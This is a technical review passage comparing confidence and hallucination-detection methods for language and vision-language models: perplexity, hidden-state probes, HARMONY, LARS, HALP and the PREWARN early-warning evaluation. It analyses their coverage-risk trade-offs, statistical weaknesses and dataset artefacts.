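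Comparing methods at the same coverage can change the explanation of a result. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for TruthRL, a method that trains a text-only language model to abstain, on nine combinations of models and datasets. TruthRL's average risk was 26.9%. At the same coverage, the risk was 31.3% when its starting model answered every question and semantic entropy was used to select which answers to give. But 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, almost the same as the 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL had the lower risk because training had improved the model's answers, not its choice of when to abstain. With mean token log-probability, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong.

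Comparing methods at a single matched coverage may still mislead, since risk-coverage curves can cross. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares average token log-probability, from which perplexity is calculated, with self-verification, in which the same model checks its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-verification reduced the error rate of the text-only model Qwen-7B at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. At a risk limit of 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. The results at 80% coverage alone would not have shown that perplexity was practically useless at the stricter limit.

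The same comparison on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced a much smaller gain. Self-verification lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but the sum of the token log-probabilities gave a lower rate, 37.5%. Dividing this sum by the answer's length gives the per-token average. Ashok and colleagues tested only the per-token version, so although their probe beat perplexity, it may not beat every score computed from the same probabilities.

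A full comparison needs the risk at every coverage, or at least over the range in which the system will run. This would require no new runs of the VLM, because the study already has two scores and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. Sorting the answers by each score is enough to draw both risk-coverage curves and compute their AURC.

### Thresholds, error bars and other models

Ashok and colleagues publish no risk-coverage curves and don't explain how they set the thresholds for each new dataset. They learned a threshold for perplexity, but if they learned it on the other datasets, some of the differences in coverage could arise because it suited the new questions badly. They took coverage and risk as their measures from Srinivasan and colleagues, but did not follow them in giving all the methods in each comparison the same permitted risk.

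Rodriguez and Rohrbach report much more for each method: the coverage at seven risk limits from 1% to 30%, the mean of those seven figures and the AURC. The lowest risk in the OKVQA results above was 39%, which exceeds even the loosest of these limits. The study does not show how many questions any of the three methods could answer at 10% or 20% risk.

The paper has no error bars for these results either. After filtering, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B had 1,232 items for CIFAR100, 542 for Food101 and 643 for Landmarks; the number for OKVQA isn't reported. If the CIFAR100 test used all 1,232 items, the model gave about 642 answers under the average method, and three or four more mistakes would have cancelled the method's lower risk. On Landmarks, the difference in risk between perplexity and the average is equivalent to a third of one answer. Most of the published coverages don't correspond to whole numbers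 of answers out of these totals, so the table may average several runs or use only some of the items. The reductions in risk on the filtered datasets are too small to show that the average is safer than perplexity.

The items are also not fully independent, because each question came with up to five images of the same entity. The 1,232 CIFAR100 items could represent as few as 247 questions. If the model doesn't connect pictures of beetles to some fact about beetles, it will probably fail on several of the five images.

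*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows one way to calculate suitable error bars. It trains each method three times with different random seeds, then draws 10,000 random resamples of the questions and seeds. For each resample, it recomputes the difference in score between two methods, using the same draw for both. The spread of those differences gives the interval. Sharing the draws removes the variation that comes from some questions being easier than others. For the VLM data, the resampling would have to draw whole questions, with all their images, instead of single items.

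Small samples would also limit what the missing curves could show at strict thresholds. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* advises against interpreting a risk estimated from fewer than 50 answers, which excludes any coverage below about 9% for the 542 Food101 items. Measuring a risk of 1% takes at least 100 answers, because one mistake among fewer would give a risk above 1%.

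All the selective-prediction results come from one VLM. The testbed included four other open models with available hidden states, two from the LLaVA family and two from InstructBLIP. LLaVA with the Mistral-7B language model had more CIFAR100 and Food101 items than the version Ashok and colleagues probed. Layer 20 might not be the right place for a probe in the other models. Perplexity was also the only baseline, although the introduction claims higher coverage than "all baselines". The study did not test semantic entropy, a probe with more than one layer, or a combination with learned weights for each score.

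## A scorer that reads probabilities and hidden states together

Ashok and colleagues averaged two scores, each a single number for the whole answer, so their average could not use details such as which word had the low probability. HARMONY, which Mushtaq and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised that November, combines the signals token by token. A small transformer receives each token in the answer with its probability and hidden state, and learns from labelled examples to turn them into one confidence score.

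### Three kinds of input, one score

The transformer is VisualBERT, which has 113 million parameters, under 2% of the number in LLaVA-7B. It accepts words and image features as vectors of a fixed length, and HARMONY converts its inputs to fit:

1. The words of the question and answer become VisualBERT's ordinary word vectors.
2. For the token probabilities, HARMONY divides the range from 0 to 1 into eight bins. A probability in bin $r$ becomes a vector with ones in the $r$-th eighth of its positions and zeros elsewhere. If the vectors had 16 positions, a probability in the third bin would have ones at positions 5 and 6.
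3. The VLM's hidden states for the question and answer tokens, all from one layer, pass through a learned matrix that shortens or lengthens them to the size of VisualBERT's image features. In LLaVA-7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

A final linear layer turns VisualBERT's output into a single score. Training adjusts VisualBERT, the matrix and the final layer together, so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. HARMONY leaves out the hidden states at the image's positions (576 in LLaVA) because the hidden states at the question's positions already carry information about the image.

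Mushtaq and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each answer with the human annotators' answers and counted it as correct if it matched at least one. They trained a separate scorer for each combination of VLM and dataset. For A-OKVQA, they trained on 13,645 questions and tested on 1,145 others. For VizWiz, they trained on 16,418 and tested on 4,319 others. The four VLMs were LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023.

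### The rival scores

Several of the competing methods need no training. Length-normalised confidence is one divided by the perplexity, and first-token confidence is the probability of the answer's first token. In self-evaluation, the VLM is asked whether its own answer is correct, and the score is the probability of the token that confirms it. The sampling methods include semantic entropy, in the version that weights each group of answers by probability.

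MSF, the 2022 selector adapted to newer VLMs, takes the average or maximum of the hidden states over all question and answer tokens and feeds the result to a two-layer network. This pooling discards token order.

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) introduced LARS, a scorer for text-only models. LARS is a transformer that receives the question and the answer, with a binned probability after each answer token. It receives the words as well as the probabilities because the same probability can correspond to different accuracy for different words. Yaldiz and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B was about equally accurate on dates and people's names but gave the dates higher probabilities. A scorer that receives the words can learn to discount Llama's probabilities for dates. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LARS had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75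 from the words alone and 0.72 from the probabilities alone.

### Results on A-OKVQA

The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Score | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised confidence | 74.55 | 77.50 | 74.13 | 65.53 |
| First-token confidence | 69.39 | 72.96 | 75.09 | 63.59 |
| Self-evaluation | 71.53 | 63.04 | 76.12 | 58.06 |
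| Semantic entropy | 78.39 | 80.83 | 73.72 | 59.05 |
| MSF | 78.66 | 77.64 | 79.93 | 76.82 |
| LARS | 79.90 | 81.46 | 80.07 | 74.63 |
| HARMONY | 83.99 | 83.72 | 81.73 | 81.84 |

HARMONY had the highest AUROC for every VLM, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The study has no error bars. If between a quarter and a third of the answers were wrong, each AUROC on 1,145 questions would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

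The choice of layer also favoured HARMONY. Mushtaq and colleagues tried every fourth layer and reported the best one, apparently chosen by its results on the test questions. LARS uses no hidden states, so it had no layer to choose. For LLaVA-7B, HARMONY's AUROC ranged from 80.8 to 84.0 over six layers. Even the worst layer beat LARS, but by one point instead of four.

The study also reports the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which Yaldiz and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Malinin and Gales. It compares the area $A$ under the rejection-accuracy curve with the areas for a random ranking and a perfect one:

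$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A random ranking has a PRR of 0 and a perfect one has a PRR of 1, however accurate the VLM is. In the first section's example of ten answers, signals A and B had AURCs of 0.25 and 0.15, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ranking and 0.40 for a random one. Their PRRs are therefore 0.52 and 0.87. HARMONY's largest lead in PRR was nine percentage points, for Qwen-VL on A-OKVQA.

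### Confident errors on unanswerable photographs

The methods compare differently on VizWiz, whose photographs come from blind people.

| Score | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised confidence | 71.94 | 75.61 | 77.57 | 71.97 |
| First-token confidence | 69.76 | 71.52 | 76.00 | 70.88 |
| Self-evaluation | 63.09 | 67.22 | 73.43 | 64.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 64.04 | 70.89 | 66.43 | 66.60 |
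| MSF | 85.66 | 86.43 | 86.62 | 85.10 |
| LARS | 80.50 | 85.29 | 86.34 | 81.37 |
| HARMONY | 87.26 | 88.71 | 86.63 | 87.47 |

About 28% of VizWiz questions are unanswerable, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). The photograph may be blurred or badly framed, or a finger may cover the lens (*VizWiz Grand Challenge*, 2018). One question asks what a can contains, and the reference answer is "unanswerable". The prompt in the HARMONY experiments asked for a word or short sentence and did not mention "unanswerable" as an option, whereas *HalluPrism* (2026) tells its models to return that answer when the image is too unclear.

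A VLM is wrong if it names a product for the unreadable can, but its language prior can still make it confident, because in ordinary text the name of a drink or food usually follows such a question. Perplexity then misses the error. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues find that self-evaluation also depends heavily on language priors.

Sampling has a similar weakness. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that scores based on repeated answers can understate uncertainty when confident image vectors suppress variation. But the way Mushtaq and colleagues computed these scores may also have made them less accurate. Their plain entropy score had an AUROC of only 34 to 42 for three of the VLMs on VizWiz, so it usually ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. The score averages the negative log-probabilities of several candidate answers from beam search, a method that collects the most probable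 answers. This means a confident model can get a higher "entropy" than an uncertain one. For example, the average is 3.2 for a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and four others 0.02 each, but only 1.6 for a model that gives all five 0.2.

Hidden states offer a way around the language prior because they can show that a photograph is blurred even when the output probabilities hardly reflect it. A scorer trained on thousands of VizWiz answers can then learn that blur usually goes with errors. LARS can detect a bad photograph only through the probabilities and the wording. This would explain why MSF beat LARS for all four VLMs, although the gap was large only for LLaVA-7B and Qwen-VL. An earlier version of the study, which Mushtaq and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, used OKVQA instead of VizWiz, and LARS beat MSF by 1.6 to 5.3 points for all three VLMs tested.

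Mushtaq and colleagues treat the hidden states as a signal of how well the answer matches the image. But a scorer that only recognised bad photographs would also do well on VizWiz, without checking any answer against its image. The study doesn't report separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions, which could distinguish these explanations.

### Coverage at 10% and 20% risk

| Dataset and VLM | MSF, 10% risk | LARS, 10% risk | HARMONY, 10% risk | MSF, 20% risk | LARS, 20% risk | HARMONY, 20% risk |
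|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-7B | 43.75% | 50.65% | 60.61% | 80.17% | 82.53% | 85.59% |
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-13B | 50.56% | 61.83% | 64.80% | 89.52% | 90.48% | 92.23% |
| A-OKVQA, InstructBLIP | 32.66% | 31.27% | 36.77% | 60.08% | 61.83% | 63.32% |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen-VL | 46.73% | 43.14% | 59.65% | 87.77% | 90.66% | 90.74% |
| VizWiz, LLaVA-7B | 15.00% | 4.91% | 16.37% | 34.15% | 21.53% | 36.03% |
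| VizWiz, LLaVA-13B | 11.90% | 8.86% | 20.24% | 37.76% | 29.08% | 41.11% |
| VizWiz, InstructBLIP | 9.15% | 6.85% | 9.23% | 19.84% | 17.13% | 19.94% |
| VizWiz, Qwen-VL | 6.01% | 1.05% | 9.64% | 22.57% | 15.34% | 28.27% |

At 10% risk on A-OKVQA, LLaVA-7B could answer about 694 of the 1,145 questions when HARMONY scored its answers, 114 more than with LARS. At 20% risk, HARMONY's lead fell to about 35 questions because all three scorers accepted most of the answers.

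HARMONY's AUROC for LLaVA-7B was 87 on VizWiz and 84 on A-OKVQA, but its coverage at 10% risk was only about a quarter as high on VizWiz. VLMs make many more mistakes on VizWiz, so they can answer fewer questions at that risk even when the scorer ranks their answers better. LARS had an AUROC of 81 for Qwen-VL on VizWiz, but at 10% risk it let the model answer only about 45 of the 4,319 questions.

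As in earlier work, these figures use the threshold that works best on the test data. Mushtaq and colleagues also chose thresholds in advance on held-out questions and measured effective reliability, with a penalty of 1 for each mistake. For LLaVA-7B, HARMONY scored 0.523 on A-OKVQA, against 0.498 for LARS and 0.492 for MSF. On VizWiz it scored 0.219, barely above MSF's 0.213. The scorers differ least when fairly risky answers are allowed, as they are with a penalty this low.

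The study shows that HARMONY ranks answers better than perplexity does, but not how many more questions it can answer at a fixed risk, because the coverage results don't include plain confidence.

### How much the signals add to each other

To measure the value of each input, Mushtaq and colleagues trained VisualBERT on different combinations for LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA.

| Input to VisualBERT | AUROC | PRR |
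|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answer | 59.45 | 23.06 |
| Text and probabilities | 80.23 | 72.17 |
| Text and hidden states | 80.72 | 71.98 |
| Text, probabilities and hidden states | 83.72 | 77.09 |

Adding either the probabilities or the hidden states to the text-only scorer raised its AUROC by about 21 points. Adding the other raised it by only another 3.0 to 3.5 points, so the two signals carry mostly the same information about errors. This is expected, since the VLM computes its probabilities from its hidden states. The further gain suggests that each signal also carries some separate information, but the gain is at most about two standard errors and comes from one VLM and one dataset.

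The gain looks smaller next to other results for the same VLM and dataset. LARS, which uses a different transformer, scored 81.46 with text and probabilities, so adding hidden states gains 2.3 points over that result. Semantic entropy scored 80.83 without any training, about the same as text combined with either probabilities or hidden states, but it needs several answers per question.

Mushtaq and colleagues did not test a plain average of confidence and MSF, or a logistic regression on the two scores. Either would have shown how much of HARMONY's advantage comes from combining the signals token by token and how much from having both. In text-only work, Zhou, Medina and Chawla combine the two kinds of signal differently. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, they use token uncertainty to pick out the important tokens and then base their prediction on those tokens' hidden states.

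The relative usefulness of probabilities and hidden states could also change in models that reason before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning makes VLMs overconfident, which would make the probabilities less useful. All the HARMONY results come from short, direct answers.

### Labelled data and unfamiliar questions

With LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, HARMONY needed at least 2,000 labelled examples to match plain confidence and about 6,000 to overtake the best existing methods. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers would do better with perplexity. Generating and labelling 13,000 to 16,000 answers took only eight to nine GPU-hours, and training a scorer took at most two. The main expense is collecting questions with human reference answers. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) avoids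 a second model by combining token probabilities with the VLM's own attention weights.

LARS needed less data in its original text-only setting, where 1,000 labelled questions were enough for it to beat the best untrained scoring function. It also transfers between models. A version trained on Llama-2-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.83 on Mistral-7B's answers, compared with 0.85 for a version trained on Mistral-7B's own. HARMONY, like a probe, works only with the VLM whose hidden states it was trained on.

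Mushtaq and colleagues tested the methods on unfamiliar questions by training on A-OKVQA and mixing growing shares of OKVQA into the test set. AUROC fell for every method, but HARMONY's stayed the highest. The mismatch between training and test data can't explain all of the decline, because AUROC also fell for plain confidence, which needs no training. In the workshop version, a HARMONY scorer trained on OKVQA scored 79.57 for LLaVA-13B, about four points below its A-OKVQA result, so errors on OKVQA are evidently harder to detect even with the right training data.

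OKVQA is also a mild test, since both datasets ask for outside knowledge about everyday photographs. Yaldiz and colleagues tested a bigger change by training LARS on general-knowledge questions and applying it to school mathematics. For Llama-2-7B, LARS had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.72 after training on mathematics, and for Llama-3-8B it did no better than plain confidence.

### Scores near 97 on PathVQA

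HARMONY's highest scores were on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. For LLaVA-13B, its AUROC was 97.31, compared with 96.89 for LARS, 96.53 for MSF and 82.35 for plain confidence. For Qwen-VL, the study reports AUROCs of 91 to 93 and PRRs of about 96 for the trained scorers. PRR is lower than AUROC everywhere else in the study, so these two columns are probably swapped.

The mix of question types accounts for part of these scores. The questions in *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) were generated from captions in textbooks and an online image library, and half have yes-or-no answers. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B got 60.8% of the yes-or-no questions right. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that LLaVA-v1.6-7B's answers to open questions contained only 11.2% of the reference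 words. If a VLM gets 61% of the yes-or-no questions and 10% of the open ones right, a scorer that uses only the question type will have an AUROC of about 78.

To get from there to 97, a scorer must also predict which yes-or-no answers are wrong, and the questions' wording may help. He and colleagues made the questions with the answer "no" by replacing a phrase with one from another caption, chosen at random. A phrase about lungs in a question about the bowel can reveal that the answer is "no". A model can also learn the answers from training, as *LLaVA-Med* (2023) showed when training on PathVQA raised a medical VLM's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 54% to 91%. HARMONY's scorer trained on 15,723 PathVQA questions, so it may have learned many of the answers too. LARS came within half a point of HARMONY without using hidden states, so the hidden states added almost nothing here.

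The reference answers are also open to doubt. In *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave five pathologists ten of the yes-or-no questions each, and the pathologists marked 17 of the 50 as impossible to score. The share varied from 0% to 70% between pathologists, partly because each saw different questions. A scorer that predicts the answers to such questions has probably learned how the dataset was made.

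A scorer this good at spotting wrong yes-or-no answers would also make abstaining on them unnecessary, because the system could give the opposite answer.

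## Warning before the first word, and how to tell whether a warning is early

HARMONY, like most of the scorers covered so far, needs the finished answer. Kogilathota and colleagues designed HALP to provide a score before the model writes anything, so that a system could abstain without generating text or send the question to a stronger model. All of HALP's warnings are therefore early. A monitor that follows a long response as the model writes it may not warn before a mistake, and AUROC doesn't measure whether it does. PREWARN, an evaluation method for text-only models published in November 2026, was designed to measure this.

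### Probes on the image and the question

The HALP study uses 10,000 questions from six existing benchmarks. Of these, 3,926 come from AMBER, 2,784 from HaloQuest, and the rest from POPE, MME, HallusionBench and MathVista. Many of the questions ask whether an object is in the picture or what state it is in. Others are trick questions or involve optical illusions, diagrams or arithmetic.

Eight open VLMs with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters answered all the questions. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and labelled it a hallucination only if it invented something, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. Under this lenient rule, the models hallucinated on 6% to 16% of the questions. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200 answers.

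Kogilathota and colleagues then ran each model once over the image and question, without letting it answer, and saved three kinds of vector:

1. The image features are the average of the vision encoder's patch vectors, taken before they reach the language model.
2. The last image token is the hidden state at the final image position inside the language model.
3. The last question token is the hidden state at the final position of the whole input, from which the model would start its answer.

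They took the two kinds of hidden state from five layers, spaced from the first to the last. For each model, vector and layer, they trained a separate probe, a small neural network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. They trained the probes on 8,000 questions and tested them on the other 2,000. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Image features | Last image token, last layer | Last question token, first layer | Last question token, halfway | Last question token, last layer |
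|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-VL | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Next | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
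| Mean | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The last question token was the best predictor for seven of the eight models. Its average AUROC rose with depth to a peak of 0.89 three quarters of the way through the layers, and only Gemma did best at the last layer. The first layer was no better than guessing in LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2, but it already scored 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL, Phi-4-VL and Llama-3.2. A model has done very little processing by the first layer, so fairly simple features of the input may be enough to predict many of those three models' mistakes.

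The two image-based probes had no information about the question, because the image comes before it in the input. An AUROC of 0.69 therefore measures how well a probe can predict a mistake from the image alone. Some of that performance could come from distinguishing between benchmarks, since MathVista's diagrams look nothing like POPE's photographs.

FastVLM is the exception, because its last question token did worse than its last image token and got worse in deeper layers. The study suggests that FastVLM combines images and text differently from the other models, but doesn't test this. The result is odd because the last question position can draw on everything at the image positions as well as the question. A mistake in locating that position when extracting the vectors would produce the same pattern.

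### From recall and precision to coverage and risk

Kogilathota and colleagues propose refusing the questions with the highest warning scores. They report recall, the share of hallucinations that the probe flags, and precision, the share of flagged questions on which the model would have hallucinated. With the hallucination rate $h$, these two figures give coverage and risk:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{h \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{h \times (1 - \text{recall})}{\text{coverage}}$$

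Gemma-3-12B hallucinated on 10.8% of questions, or about 216 of the 2,000 in the test set. The last-question-token probe had a recall of 70.8%, so it flagged 153 of those 216. Its precision was 57.3%, so it flagged 267 questions overall, including 114 that Gemma would have answered correctly. If the system refuses all 267, it answers 1,733 questions, a coverage of 87%. It still gets 63 of those wrong, a risk of 3.6%, compared with 10.8% if it answered everything.

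The same calculation works for the other models if their hallucination rates in the test set match those for all 10,000 questions.

| Model | Risk when answering everything | Recall | Precision | Coverage after refusals | Risk after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.8% | 57.0% | 48.6% | 93% | 2.7% |
| Molmo-7B | 12.7% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 81% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.8% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 87% | 3.6% |
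| Phi-4-VL | 10.1% | 66.8% | 51.4% | 87% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 9.9% | 62.4% | 51.8% | 88% | 4.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | 12.2% | 69.2% | 49.8% | 83% | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-Next | 15.6% | 68.8% | 53.9% | 80% | 6.1% |
| FastVLM-7B | 9.0% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 85% | 7.9% |

For every model except FastVLM, refusing 7% to 20% of the questions cuts the risk by more than half. Gemma's refusals prevent 153 wrong answers but also remove 114 right ones, so they improve effective reliability if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.75 times the reward for a right one. If the penalty exceeds about 26 times the reward, the 63 remaining mistakes outweigh the 1,670 right answers, and it would be better to refuse every question.

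These risks are uncertain. Gemma made 63 mistakes in 1,733 answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 4.5%. Kogilathota and colleagues also chose each threshold on the test set, picking the best of nine by F1, a score that combines recall and precision. With only nine options, this probably inflated the results very little. The larger problem is that F1 ignores any risk limit. None of the models reached 2% risk at the chosen threshold, and the paper reports too few results at other thresholds to show how many questions they could answer at 1% risk.

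Precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. Gemma's probe flags 71% of wrong answers and 6.4% of right ones. If those rates stayed the same on harder questions where Gemma was wrong 30% of the time, coverage would fall to 74% and risk would rise to 11.8%, which is higher than the risk on the original questions with no refusals.

### What the pooled score hides

About two thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers. The hidden state at the end of the question largely determines the model's first word, so a probe can probably tell from it whether the model is about to say "yes". If the model tends to confirm objects that aren't there, knowing that a "yes" is coming helps predict errors without any check against the image. For example, if 80% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones were "yes", a detector that flagged every "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.65. *Quantifying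 Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) found that removing yes-or-no and other two-way questions from the text dataset HotpotQA lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, reversed flagged yes-or-no answers instead of withholding them. Their detector measures how each attention head divides its attention between the image and different parts of the text. Reversing the flagged answers raised F1 by an average of 2.8 points on POPE and 7.0 on AMBER across four VLMs. Reversing only works if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. HALP's precision is just above 50% for Gemma and just below 50% for Qwen2.5-VL, although the figures for yes-or-no questions alone could differ.

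Pooling six benchmarks also raises AUROC, because the models find some kinds of question much harder than others. The study sorts the questions into eight domains, with average hallucination rates from 6% to 47%. These rates imply that a score based only on the domain would have an AUROC of about 0.63. The probes detect more than the domain, since their AUROC averages 0.86 within each of the two largest domains, attribute recognition and visual understanding. However, each domain may mix benchmarks of different difficulty.

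The average AUROC was much lower in other domains. It was 0.694 for questions about knowledge and identity, which cover celebrities, landmarks and artworks. Linking failures would occur on these questions, and the models hallucinated on 21% of them. On questions about video sequences, the hallucination rate was 47% and the AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. The dataset had only 170 video questions, about 34 of them in the test set, so this result doesn't differ reliably from 0.5. Still, HALP showed no ability to predict errors in the domain where the models hallucinated most often.

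The split between training and test questions may have helped the probes as well. Kogilathota and colleagues balanced it by hallucination type but don't mention keeping training and test images separate. AMBER has 3,926 questions for only 1,004 images, about four per image, so most test images probably also appeared in training. A probe could then learn which images lead to hallucinations. Wang and colleagues avoided this by putting all the questions about an image in the same part of the split.

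### The missing comparisons

The HALP study reports no perplexity baseline. Perplexity normally needs a finished answer, but here it would have been available almost as early as the probe. The pass over the image and question that produces the hidden states also produces probabilities for the answer's first token. For a one-token answer such as "yes", that token's probability ranks answers just as perplexity does. This baseline would need no training, and the system could still refuse before showing any text.

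Wang and colleagues tested answer probability on POPE and AMBER, which together supply just over half of HALP's questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.93 on POPE and 0.90 on AMBER, while a linear probe on hidden states had 0.95 and 0.97. For Qwen3.5-9B, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.95 on both benchmarks, and the probe had 0.97 and 0.98. For two older models, answer probability did far worse than the probe.

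These figures aren't comparable with HALP's, because Wang and colleagues scored both "yes" and "no" for every question instead of only the answer the model would have chosen. A model that gets 90% of the questions right gives the correct word a higher probability than the wrong one 90% of the time. Much of the AUROC for probability therefore reflects the model's accuracy rather than how well probability detects its mistakes. Neither study shows how close first-token probability would come to HALP's 0.87.

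Kogilathota and colleagues also trained and tested the HALP probes on the same six benchmarks. They trained new probes for every model, so their claim that the probes generalise across architectures applies to the procedure, not to a trained probe. They don't report how a probe performs on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. *VIB-Probe* (2026) tests this by training a detector on one part of POPE and using it to score image descriptions and answers from other benchmarks.

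Detectors work less well before the answer exists than after, and HALP doesn't measure the difference. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, compared the best detectors of each kind on five models answering text-only questions. On SQuAD, a dataset with short answers, the AUROC of the early detectors was 0.5 to 10.8 points lower, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts, it was up to 13.9 points lower. They conclude that as the reasoning gets more complex, more of the uncertainty arises while the model is writing.

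If the system samples its tokens, then before generation it is also partly a matter of chance whether the answer will be wrong. A model might answer a question correctly seven times out of ten, but a label based on one answer records only right or wrong. HALP trains its probes on such labels. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers and used the share of wrong ones, 0.3 in this example, as the training target. On SQuAD, this raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B.

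The time saved by refusing before the first word depends on the length of the answer. Kogilathota and colleagues measured 10 to 15 milliseconds for the probe, which they reported as under 1% of the time needed to process a question and generate 100 tokens. Refusing before a long description saves nearly all the generation time, but most of the benchmark's questions need only a one-word answer.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

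HALP gives one score per question at a fixed moment, so AUROC is a reasonable measure of it. A monitor that scores every token of a long response is harder to evaluate. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks for such a monitor. Suppose a response has 1,500 tokens and goes wrong at token 1,000, which they call the onset of the failure. Response classification labels the whole response once it is complete. Failure detection raises an alarm while the failure is under way, for example at token 1,050. Early warning raises an alarm before the onset, perhaps at token 900, while there is still time to stop or redirect the model.

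Evaluators usually score a response by its highest token score and compute AUROC from that, so the result is the same whether the highest score occurs at token 900 or token 1,400. De Negri and colleagues cite a medical example of the same problem. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had begun to test for or treat an infection, its AUROC was 0.47.

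Their evaluation method, PREWARN, has three steps:

1. On validation data, set the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen budget. With a budget of 5%, the monitor may raise an alarm on at most 5% of the responses that contain no failure.
2. Run the monitor on new responses with that threshold.
3. Compare each alarm with the onset. The early-warning rate is the share of first alarms that come before it, counting only failed responses in which the monitor raised an alarm. The lead is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset.

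PREWARN was applied to repetition loops, in which a language model repeats a passage until it reaches its length limit. Three text-only models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test-set response that had reached the limit. The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible.

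The main monitors were linear probes on the hidden state at each token, trained to respond from 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe uses the unmodified model, while an adapted probe is trained along with small additions to the layers below it, which requires a second pass through those layers. The table gives early-warning rates with a 5% budget.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
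| Alarms at random tokens | 24.6% | 34.0% | 16.7% |
| Alarm when the response reaches the length limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amount of repeated text so far | 29.6% | 35.8% | 20.3% |
| Average log-probability of recent tokens | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.2% |
| Frozen probe | 65.8% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| Adapted probe, same layer | 69.5% | 65.5% | 30.9% |

On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes warned before most loops, with median leads of 172 and 137 tokens. On Mistral, the median alarm came 108 tokens after the onset, so the probe was useful only for detection. None of the six untrained baselines warned much more often than random alarms. The rule based on the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models because every loop runs to the limit, but it can never warn of a loop in advance.

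### Equal AUROC, different timing

Probes also differed in timing. At the same layer of Apertus, two frozen probes and an adapted one all had AUROCs of at least 0.998, but the adapted probe flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before the onset as either of the others. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe, and the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by warnings on the test data (rank correlation 0.33).

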